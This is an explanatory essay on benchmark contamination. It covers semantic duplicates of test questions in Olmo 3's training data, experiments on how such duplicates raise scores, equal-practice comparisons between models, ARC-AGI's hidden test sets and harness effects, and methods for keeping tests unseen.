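Most developers keep their training data private, so researchers have to infer what a model trained on from how it behaves, such as whether it completes half a question word for word or does worse once the numbers change. Even most models described as open source are only "open weights" models, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*, meaning that anyone can download the finished model but its datasets and training process are private.

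Olmo 3 is one of the few exceptions. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released it in 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The institute also released the code, many intermediate versions of the model, and the training data for every stage, including about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). One reason for this openness was the confusion over random rewards, which outsiders could not resolve because they could not examine the training data of models like Qwen2.5.

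Anyone can search the Olmo 3 data for an exact copy of a test question, but finding a reworded version is much harder.

### How the search worked

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates, meaning differently worded relatives, of questions from four tests: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming contest problems), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MuSR (long murder mysteries with two suspects).

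They began with an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar content get similar lists. They ran it on all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and on a random 1% of its pretraining data. They then compared each test question with each training passage by cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two lists. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

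Even among pairs with a similarity score above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates. For MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers therefore took up to 100 close matches per question from each of five datasets and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge them. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs Flash had accepted.

The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered the same task. When the training problem was a broader version of the test question, the judge missed 16.5% of pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces.

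This is one of the pairs they found:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| MBPP question | Write a function to find the volume of a sphere. |
| Main line of its solution | `volume = (4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r` |
| Training example | `double VolSphere(double x){ return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3); }` |

The solution is in Python, while the training example is in a C-family language and contains a bug. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns a volume that is a quarter too small. The example still shows a model the task and nearly the right formula.

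Other pairs have different problem statements but can be solved with the same algorithm. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its partner in the training data is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but a solver still has to think of that. In a sample of the confirmed pairs, 43% for MBPP and 63% for CodeForces were of this kind.

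### What it found

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates.

False matches, on the other hand, could inflate the figures. In the manual check, the first judge accepted about 5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, a question with 100 unrelated candidates would get at least one false duplicate more than 99% of the time. The second judge should have removed many of these, but a figure of 100% is still weaker evidence when each question has hundreds of chances for a false match. For about 90% of MBPP problems, the closest match was a duplicate. This is better evidence because a 5% error rate cannot explain it.

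Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test on which the developers had reported the model's score. They have since fixed the error. The model's score had risen from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage of training, where the researchers found no copies, and then to 32.9% in the stage that included them. The copies therefore probably explain only a small part of the total improvement. Outsiders could not have made that estimate if the training data had been closed.

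### Why text filters miss these pairs

Developers usually look for leaked questions by matching text. OpenAI searched for 13-word sequences shared by a test and a training document for GPT-3, and for shared 50-character strings for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several such filters to the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
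| GPT-4's | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

For example, the sphere question has only ten words, so it cannot share a run of 13 words with any text, and the code beside it is in another language.

The comparison probably understates the share of duplicates a text filter would catch in raw data. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered at least some of the data, which would have removed many of the easy matches. The table therefore shows how few of the remaining duplicates a text filter can catch.

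Of nine model releases the researchers surveyed, only Gemini 2.5's mentions filtering by meaning, and it gives no details. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a more recent report on two Nvidia models, describes a filter that finds training examples similar to test questions and has a language model judge each one. The judge can label an example as a paraphrase or as "method leakage", labels that cover much of what text matching misses. In the developers' checks, it identified 87.5% of contaminated examples in one set and 79.1% in another, and wrongly flagged only one harmless example.

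Even with a perfect filter, developers would have to decide how closely an example can resemble a test question before they remove it. A model trained without any relatives of MBPP's exercises would have seen almost no code for sorting a dictionary, picking out even numbers or finding what two lists have in common, and it would be of little use for programming. Nvidia's developers also have to make this decision, since they remove only examples that the judge rates as severely contaminated.

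### Training on half a test

To find out whether such duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split tests in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for Olmo 3 to imitate.

The researchers could make duplicates of MuSR questions systematically, because each mystery starts as a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motives and opportunities, which a language model turns into a story. They kept the tree and generated a new story. As a comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the passages in Olmo 3's training data that were most similar to the test questions but not duplicates of them.

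| Test and training material | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** no extra training | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Similar text | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| **MBPP:** no extra training | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
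| Similar text | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

(The scores without extra training are for the whole test.)

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, while similar text made little difference. On MBPP, the gain on the other half was about 7 points, or one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. On ZebraLogic, by contrast, paraphrased puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, although exact copies raised scores by 11.5 points on one half and 6.5 on the other.

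The researchers conclude from the similar-text results that resemblance in topic does not produce the gains. For MuSR, though, the closest passages they found had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a murder mystery. They did not try training on new murder mysteries that duplicate none of the test questions. Those might have helped just as much, since the model did equally well on mysteries with and without a duplicate in its training data. It seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery, partly by imitating Claude. Its accuracy rose to 87% with Claude's solutions but only about 82% with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

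The related tests in the last column are also weak evidence that the gains were shallow. For MuSR, the researchers used TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, but the model scored 28%, and guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard could hide a real improvement. For ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that have little to do with logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a closely related test on which the model already did reasonably well. That test was HumanEval, and semantic duplicates raised the model's score on it by almost 12 points. The experiments clearly show that duplicates can improve scores on unseen questions from the same test, but they show much less clearly that the improvement is limited to that test.

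### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

A model trained only on duplicates may behave differently from one that sees them occasionally, so the researchers also estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. About 40% of the MBPP matches they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were duplicates. Multiplying 40% by 0.1% gives 0.04%, or 4 duplicates of a given question in every 10,000 training examples.

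They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 questions after ten passes through the data.

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
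| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in each case. The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing. It showed no gain on these questions after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

Four duplicates per question is a realistic rate for basic Python exercises, but the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data. And because they added duplicates of 125 questions at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, a higher share than all but a few models will have seen.

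The results for Qwen3 show why comparing seen and unseen questions fails here. These are its gains over the version that trained without duplicates:

| Added to training | Seen questions | Unseen questions | Surplus on seen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 38.8 points | 6.6 points | 32.2 points |
| Semantic duplicates | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

A researcher who compared scores on the test with scores on fresh items would notice the effect of exact copies immediately. But for semantic duplicates, the same comparison would attribute only 3.3 points of the 13.2-point gain to exposure, and the other 9.9 would look like general improvement. The newly written grade-school problems in GSM1k have the same limitation, as do private test sets when similar problems are public.

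Training a model twice, once with such relatives and once without, would directly show how much they contribute to its performance. Spiesberger and colleagues write that nobody has yet tried such a strict separation. It would be expensive but possible with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter version once would cost about $2.75 million, and a smaller model would cost less.

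### Giving every model the same practice

Equal practice offers a cheaper comparison, and it does not require knowing what any model trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task material before testing it, which all but erased newer models' leads on MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated each lead with this equation:

accuracy = *a* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

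*C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the level below which models can only guess, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

The practice material for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems. Older models gained far more from this practice than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already done something similar.

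To check the method, the researchers gave copies of the older models some practice, which put them 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. When both groups then received the full practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

After this practice, being newer no longer gave models an advantage. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher, and computation predicted scores even more accurately than before.

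The researchers also tried five harder tests, using the same practice material as before.

| Test | Newer models' lead before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder academic questions) | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Newer models may have kept their lead on MMLU Pro because its questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. Newer models also had an advantage on GPQA that general multiple-choice practice could remove, even though GPQA's creators restrict access to the questions to prevent leaks.

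The 56 models date from 2021 to mid-2024, and none had more than 70 billion parameters. They came before today's reasoning models, so we can't infer from the finding how much of the progress since then comes from practice. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on the leading commercial models, because they can't download the weights.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 practice examples and found that its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the examples. They therefore replaced the examples with two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model practises on a single solved problem. In the second, it practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward for giving its own most common answer.

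They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published results, these versions outscored the original by 27 points on average. After all the models were given the same practice, the lead almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model and stayed ahead.

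This is the same Qwen model that could recite many of MATH-500's questions, so it may have caught up partly by recalling leaked answers. Leaks are unlikely to explain everything, because Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern in Llama models. They also had models practise on one half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other, and found almost no difference between the halves. That rules out overfitting to the practised half, but not leaks from pretraining, which would affect both halves.

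### Whether practice should count

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think developers will always prepare models for tests in some way, so it makes more sense to give every model the same preparation than to forbid it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where some runners had an advantage because they had trained at altitude. They recall that the organizers did not ban this, and that altitude training became normal for everyone.

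This reflects a broader view that learning a task from examples is just learning. Someone who has practised hundreds of sorting exercises and can now sort anything has learned to sort. If developers can bring most useful tasks into training, users may not care how a model would do without the practice. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a fair objection to their own work, but reply that developers should then disclose that test and training material overlap. They also doubt that filling the gaps between known examples is always as good as handling something new.

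*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) takes a stricter view, counting paraphrases, solution fragments and synthetic data as contamination if they point a model towards the answer, even after developers have removed the original questions. On this view, a test should measure what a model can do beyond the tasks it has trained on. This matters especially for probes, because researchers usually choose a small task to learn about a wider ability. MuSR's murder mysteries, for example, are supposed to test reasoning over long stories in general, but a model that improves by 20 points after training on them may be no better at working out from witness statements who caused an accident.

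Preparing models for many tests seems to improve them more generally than preparing them for a few. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chose pretraining text for its similarity to practice questions from standard benchmarks. Across more than 500 models, this matched the performance of a strong existing method with less than half the computation. When the text was chosen to match the ten tests later used for evaluation, the models did best on those tests but lost some broader ability. When it was chosen to match 39 other tests, the models still matched or beat the existing method on the original ten.

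The two views conflict less once the claim is specific:

| Claim about a newer model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It can now do this kind of task | Higher scores on fresh items, whatever it trained on |
| Its lead over an older model comes from more than task practice | A lead that remains after both have had the same practice |
| It has improved at the wider ability behind the task | Gains on related tests that neither model has practised and that are not too hard for them |

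The first is enough for someone who wants to use the model for that task, but claiming that a newer model has overcome a general weakness requires the third.

Giving models equal practice can also show that an older model's failure was less serious than it looked. Pythia, a family of small models from 2022, did no better than guessing on MMLU, but after practice its scores followed the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The Pythia models had evidently learned more than their first scores showed, but couldn't yet express it in multiple-choice answers. If an older model passes a probe after brief practice on similar items, the newer model's success is also less of an advance.

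## The ARC-AGI puzzles and their private test sets

Giving every model equal practice requires access to its weights. Test makers can instead keep their questions secret so that developers can't copy them. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. GPT-3 scored 0% on them in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, as quoted in Willison (2024). In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the harder second version, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

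### A small puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. A cell can hold one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as digits. This invented example is much easier than the real ones:

| | Example 1: before | After | Example 2: before | After | Test | Answer |
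|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 3 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 4 0 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 6 0 0 | 6 0 0 | 0 0 2 | 4 0 2 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 2 |

The first example could mean that a coloured cell fills its whole column. In the second, the cell above the 6 stays empty, so the colour must spread only downwards.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle follows a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it. The rules need only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and small numbers. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it. An average person might therefore still fail many of the puzzles.

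### Who sees the questions

Anyone can download the public puzzles, including 400 meant for training. ARC-AGI-2 also has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set and uses the private set to decide its annual competition.

The first hidden set is only semi-private because commercial models run on their developers' computers, and ARC Prize has to send each question there. A developer might keep the questions in a log to investigate misuse, and a later training run might include that log. ARC Prize therefore requires developers to agree to store nothing, but it still acknowledges in its testing policy that some questions may leak over time.

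In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a policy that let it keep all traffic to some models for 30 days, to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. ARC Prize declined to send its hidden questions to Claude Fable 5 on those terms, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic changed the terms when it launched Fable 5.1.

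The private set avoids the problem because competition entrants submit their programs, which then run offline. Developers of closed models do not share their weights, so the leading commercial models have no scores on the best-protected questions.

A second hidden set also protects against score gains from repeated attempts. During the competition, entrants see their scores on the semi-private puzzles and can keep whichever version does best. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The final ranking uses the private set, and entrants don't see their scores on it during the competition.

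ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing models' scores on public and semi-private questions. Developers can train on the public questions, which may inflate scores on them. If the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private questions may have leaked too. This check becomes less useful as models improve, because two scores close to 100% have almost no gap between them even without a leak.

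### Practice without the questions

Overfitting normally means that a model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, so testing it on hidden questions reveals the problem. Chollet and colleagues describe another kind, knowledge overfitting. Reasoning models can solve puzzles that differ somewhat from those they trained on. If the public and private puzzles are very similar, a model trained on many public ones may do well on the private ones without having seen any of them. Its score then overstates how well it handles unfamiliar tasks.

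Olmo 3's gains on unseen MuSR mysteries were a similar effect. It can also happen with ARC, even though every puzzle has a different rule, because the rules can share parts, such as reflecting a shape or filling an enclosed area.

Chollet and colleagues believe that knowledge overfitting was already happening on both the first and second versions of ARC-AGI. They cite a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as arrays of whole numbers. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC conventionally shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers only 1 time in 90. Gemini had almost certainly trained on ARC material and could recognize the format from the numbers alone.

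The public puzzles use the same colours, so a model trained only on those could have written the remark. It is therefore not evidence that Gemini knew any private answers. It also does not show how much the familiarity helped, since knowing that 3 is green is not enough to work out a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect on scores. ARC Prize (2025) adds that it cannot tell whether the overfitting was intentional.

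A better test for leaked questions would show a model the example pairs and ask it to reproduce the test input grid. Even a good solver, which can work out a puzzle's answer, could not infer which input grid the puzzle's author chose. A model that reproduced a large input grid exactly would almost certainly have been trained on the puzzle, although, as with MATH-500, a failure to reproduce it would not prove that the model had never been trained on it.

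Some puzzles can be solved without any earlier training. CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 parameters, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, although its designers knew the format. On ARC-AGI-2, it solved about 4%.

### From 24% to 91%

NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The team generated many artificial puzzles to train its model on. It also used test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the example pairs of each new puzzle before answering.

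The foundation announced the next results on 4 December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score.

A rise of 67 points on 120 puzzles is too large to be chance, and leaked answers are very unlikely because only the foundation and its few trusted partners had the questions. So the programs can solve new puzzles of this kind. They also score about as well as Opus 5 did on the semi-private set, which makes it less likely that commercial models needed leaked answers to reach 90%.

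But the competition does not test whether such a program can do anything else. Entrants can train on as many similar puzzles as they like, and they may also have had better open models to start from in 2026. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. It is far smaller than any leading language model, so its score probably comes more from practice on such puzzles than from general ability.

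### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

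The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number needed by people new to the game. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game with no more actions than this human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize studied 160 of these models' replays and reasoning records and found that the models often mistook the new games for Tetris, Frogger or other games they knew. GPT-5.5 played one game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, and scored 0%. Models make a similar mistake when they give the stock answer to an altered riddle.

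Models sometimes finished a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. It then applied the same wrong theory to the second level and never recovered.

Scores rose quickly from July. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
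|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The last two columns differ only in the software around the model. Astra scores well below the human baseline on the standard harness but nearly matches it with the provider adapter.

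### What a model remembers between moves

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple games. It explains the low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Before the next action, Sol saw a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold no more than 42 pictures. Games can last much longer. In one, Opus 4.7 did not discover a new mechanism on the second level until step 227.

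OpenAI changed two settings that it also uses in its own products. With retained reasoning, the model keeps its earlier thoughts. With compaction, it summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

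These were OpenAI's own results on public games, but the foundation later found an even larger effect on hidden ones. Its provider adapter preserves reasoning between requests and uses compaction, whereas its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The foundation ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
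|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot on the standard harness, perhaps because it let the model reconstruct more of the information it had lost. With the adapter, Astra did well at every reasoning level shown, so extra reasoning could improve little. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 on the standard harness.

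The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings if they weren't created for ARC-AGI-3 and anyone using the API can turn them on. He acknowledges that different settings make companies harder to compare, but finds this acceptable if the settings and cost are clear. The headline's comparison is also flawed because Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

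A harness can also do much more than provide memory. Zeng and colleagues' software, Schema, has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games, Schema raised Sol's score to 95.35%, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99%. The models' weights did not change. These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the researchers used a stronger model or setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while building the software.

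Sol's low official score was therefore largely due to its harness. But a better harness cannot explain all of the later progress, because Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, compared with Sol's 7.8%. Part of that rise could still come from changes to the standard harness, since OpenAI's July description of the harness's notes differs slightly from the foundation's September description.

### Practice on similar games

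ARC Prize (2026) says that models cannot memorize ARC-AGI-3's games because of its hidden set. That holds for the individual hidden games as long as they do not leak, but a developer could still build hundreds of similar games and train a model to explore them.

| Possible reason for a high score | Semi-private questions | Private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions themselves | Unlikely if companies keep their agreements | Very unlikely |
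| Keeping whichever version scores best on them | Possible in the competition | Unlikely |
| Practice on similar puzzles or games | Possible | Possible |
| A more helpful harness | Possible | Possible |

ARC Prize's rules let anyone practise on the public tasks, but if a company targets the hidden sets, the foundation may remove its results or exclude it from future tests. For its verified leaderboard, the foundation favours companies with large commercial revenues, reasoning that their customers press them to build models that generalize. This is a weak safeguard, since a company can add some game practice to a model's training without making the model worse for customers.

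OpenAI trained its o3 model on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December 2024, the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI staff said that these puzzles were a tiny part of o3's training data and that they had done no work aimed specifically at the test. The foundation had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the puzzles had helped.

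The rise to 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 started a similar argument. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, which helped the model explore and plan in unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

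Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. It improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type, although the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

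Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring much lower overall. He added that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less.

The smaller gain on Witness is some evidence of practice, but the two tests measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a model plays, and nearly all earlier models scored close to zero, so a moderate improvement in planning might raise scores sharply. Opus 5 probably gained from both better reasoning and familiarity with this kind of game, and it is not possible to separate the two effects using the published results.

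The foundation's main response to leaks and practice is to release a new version roughly every year. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Models have had less relevant practice when a format is new, but developers can start building similar tasks as soon as they see it. The first scores are therefore the best measure of how models handle unfamiliar tasks, unless the harness holds the models back, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

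## Ways to keep a test unseen, and their limits

Some test makers keep their questions secret, as ARC Prize does. Test makers also use questions newer than the model, replace old questions on a schedule, generate questions with a program, or mark their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. These methods mainly guard against training on the exact test questions. A developer can still train a model on similar material or fix the known failure, and a better harness can still raise the score.

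| Design | What it rules out when it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed questions | Training on the questions | Leaks during testing; practice on similar questions |
| Questions newer than the model | Training on the questions | Older copies of the same text; practice |
| Regularly replaced questions | Training on the newest questions | Leaks of the older ones; practice |
| Program-generated questions | Memorized answers | Practice on the program's output |
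| Marker strings | Training on marked copies | Unmarked copies; developers who do not filter |

### Sealed questions

To test a model on ARC Prize's hidden sets, either the developer hands over the model or the foundation sends out the questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, a secure computing environment that brings the model and the questions together. The paper still objects that private testing limits how often anyone can run a test, and that its cost puts open-source developers at a disadvantage.

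Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a question is ambiguous, whether its answer is wrong, or whether the hidden set is as hard as the public one. Publishing each set after its last use would allow these checks.

### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its training ended. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes an early check in which GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The recent problems might have been harder. However, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, cite research on the contest site Codeforces in which models' scores fell sharply for problems published after their training cutoffs. Difficulty would not easily explain a drop at that date.

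The method depends on knowing both dates, and even then a recent date does not guarantee that a text is new. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collects newly published stories, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and program code for each evaluation. Its July 2026 set has 7,000 samples. It measures how well a model predicts each text, rather than how well it answers questions. The score, called the compression rate, is the size the text could be compressed to using the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. For example, a 1,000-byte passage (8,000 bits) that could be compressed to 480 bits has a rate of 6%, about the average for the best of the 80 models. Models with lower rates also tend to do better on MMLU.

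Despite the test's name, Tan and colleagues do not guarantee that its texts are absent from training data. Records of publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete. A model may also have seen an earlier copy of a text, since a story posted in July may have appeared elsewhere years before, and a new program file may contain old code. The researchers remove near-duplicates from their collection but cannot compare it with training data that developers keep private.

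The same set also becomes less reliable with each new generation of models, because later models can train on it. A study of gap closure therefore needs questions newer than the newest model it tests. That model must also be tested without web search, or it could look up the answers.

### Regularly replaced questions

LiveBench deals with aging by replacing its questions, which draw on recent mathematics contests, news articles, scientific papers and datasets. In one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to the summary of a new paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. White and colleagues plan to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, which would renew the whole test in about six months. They plan to start with the oldest and easiest tasks and keep new questions private for a month.

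The first updates were slower. By the time White and colleagues tested models from November 2024, about five months after the launch, they had added 90 questions and replaced 132, so more than three quarters of the 1,000 questions still dated from the launch. They acknowledge that some programming questions and lightly reworded contest problems were from November 2023, and that recent models had probably trained on some of them.

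Replacing the easiest tasks also makes the test harder, so an unchanged model's score can fall from one month to the next. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that such a test has no stable baseline for measuring progress. White and colleagues address this by rerunning the listed models after each update, but they keep only the 40 to 50 best or most popular models on the list. Anyone studying whether a gap has closed also needs the older model that showed it, and the developer may have withdrawn that model by then.

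### Questions from a program

A dynamically generated test uses a program to create new questions for every evaluation, as RandomCalculation does. *DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to seven kinds of problem in arithmetic, logic and algorithms. For an arithmetic problem, the program builds a tree with random numbers at the tips and a random operation at every other point. It calculates the value at the root, describes the tree in words, and asks the model for that value. If the tree adds 4 and 7 and then squares the result, the answer is 121. Deeper trees need more steps, so researchers can control the difficulty by changing the depth.

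A tree with eight starting numbers and two branches at every join has seven operations. If each starting number has ten possible values and each operation is one of six, there are 10⁸ × 6⁷, or about 28 trillion, such problems. Two evaluations will almost never share a question, so memorizing answers won't help.

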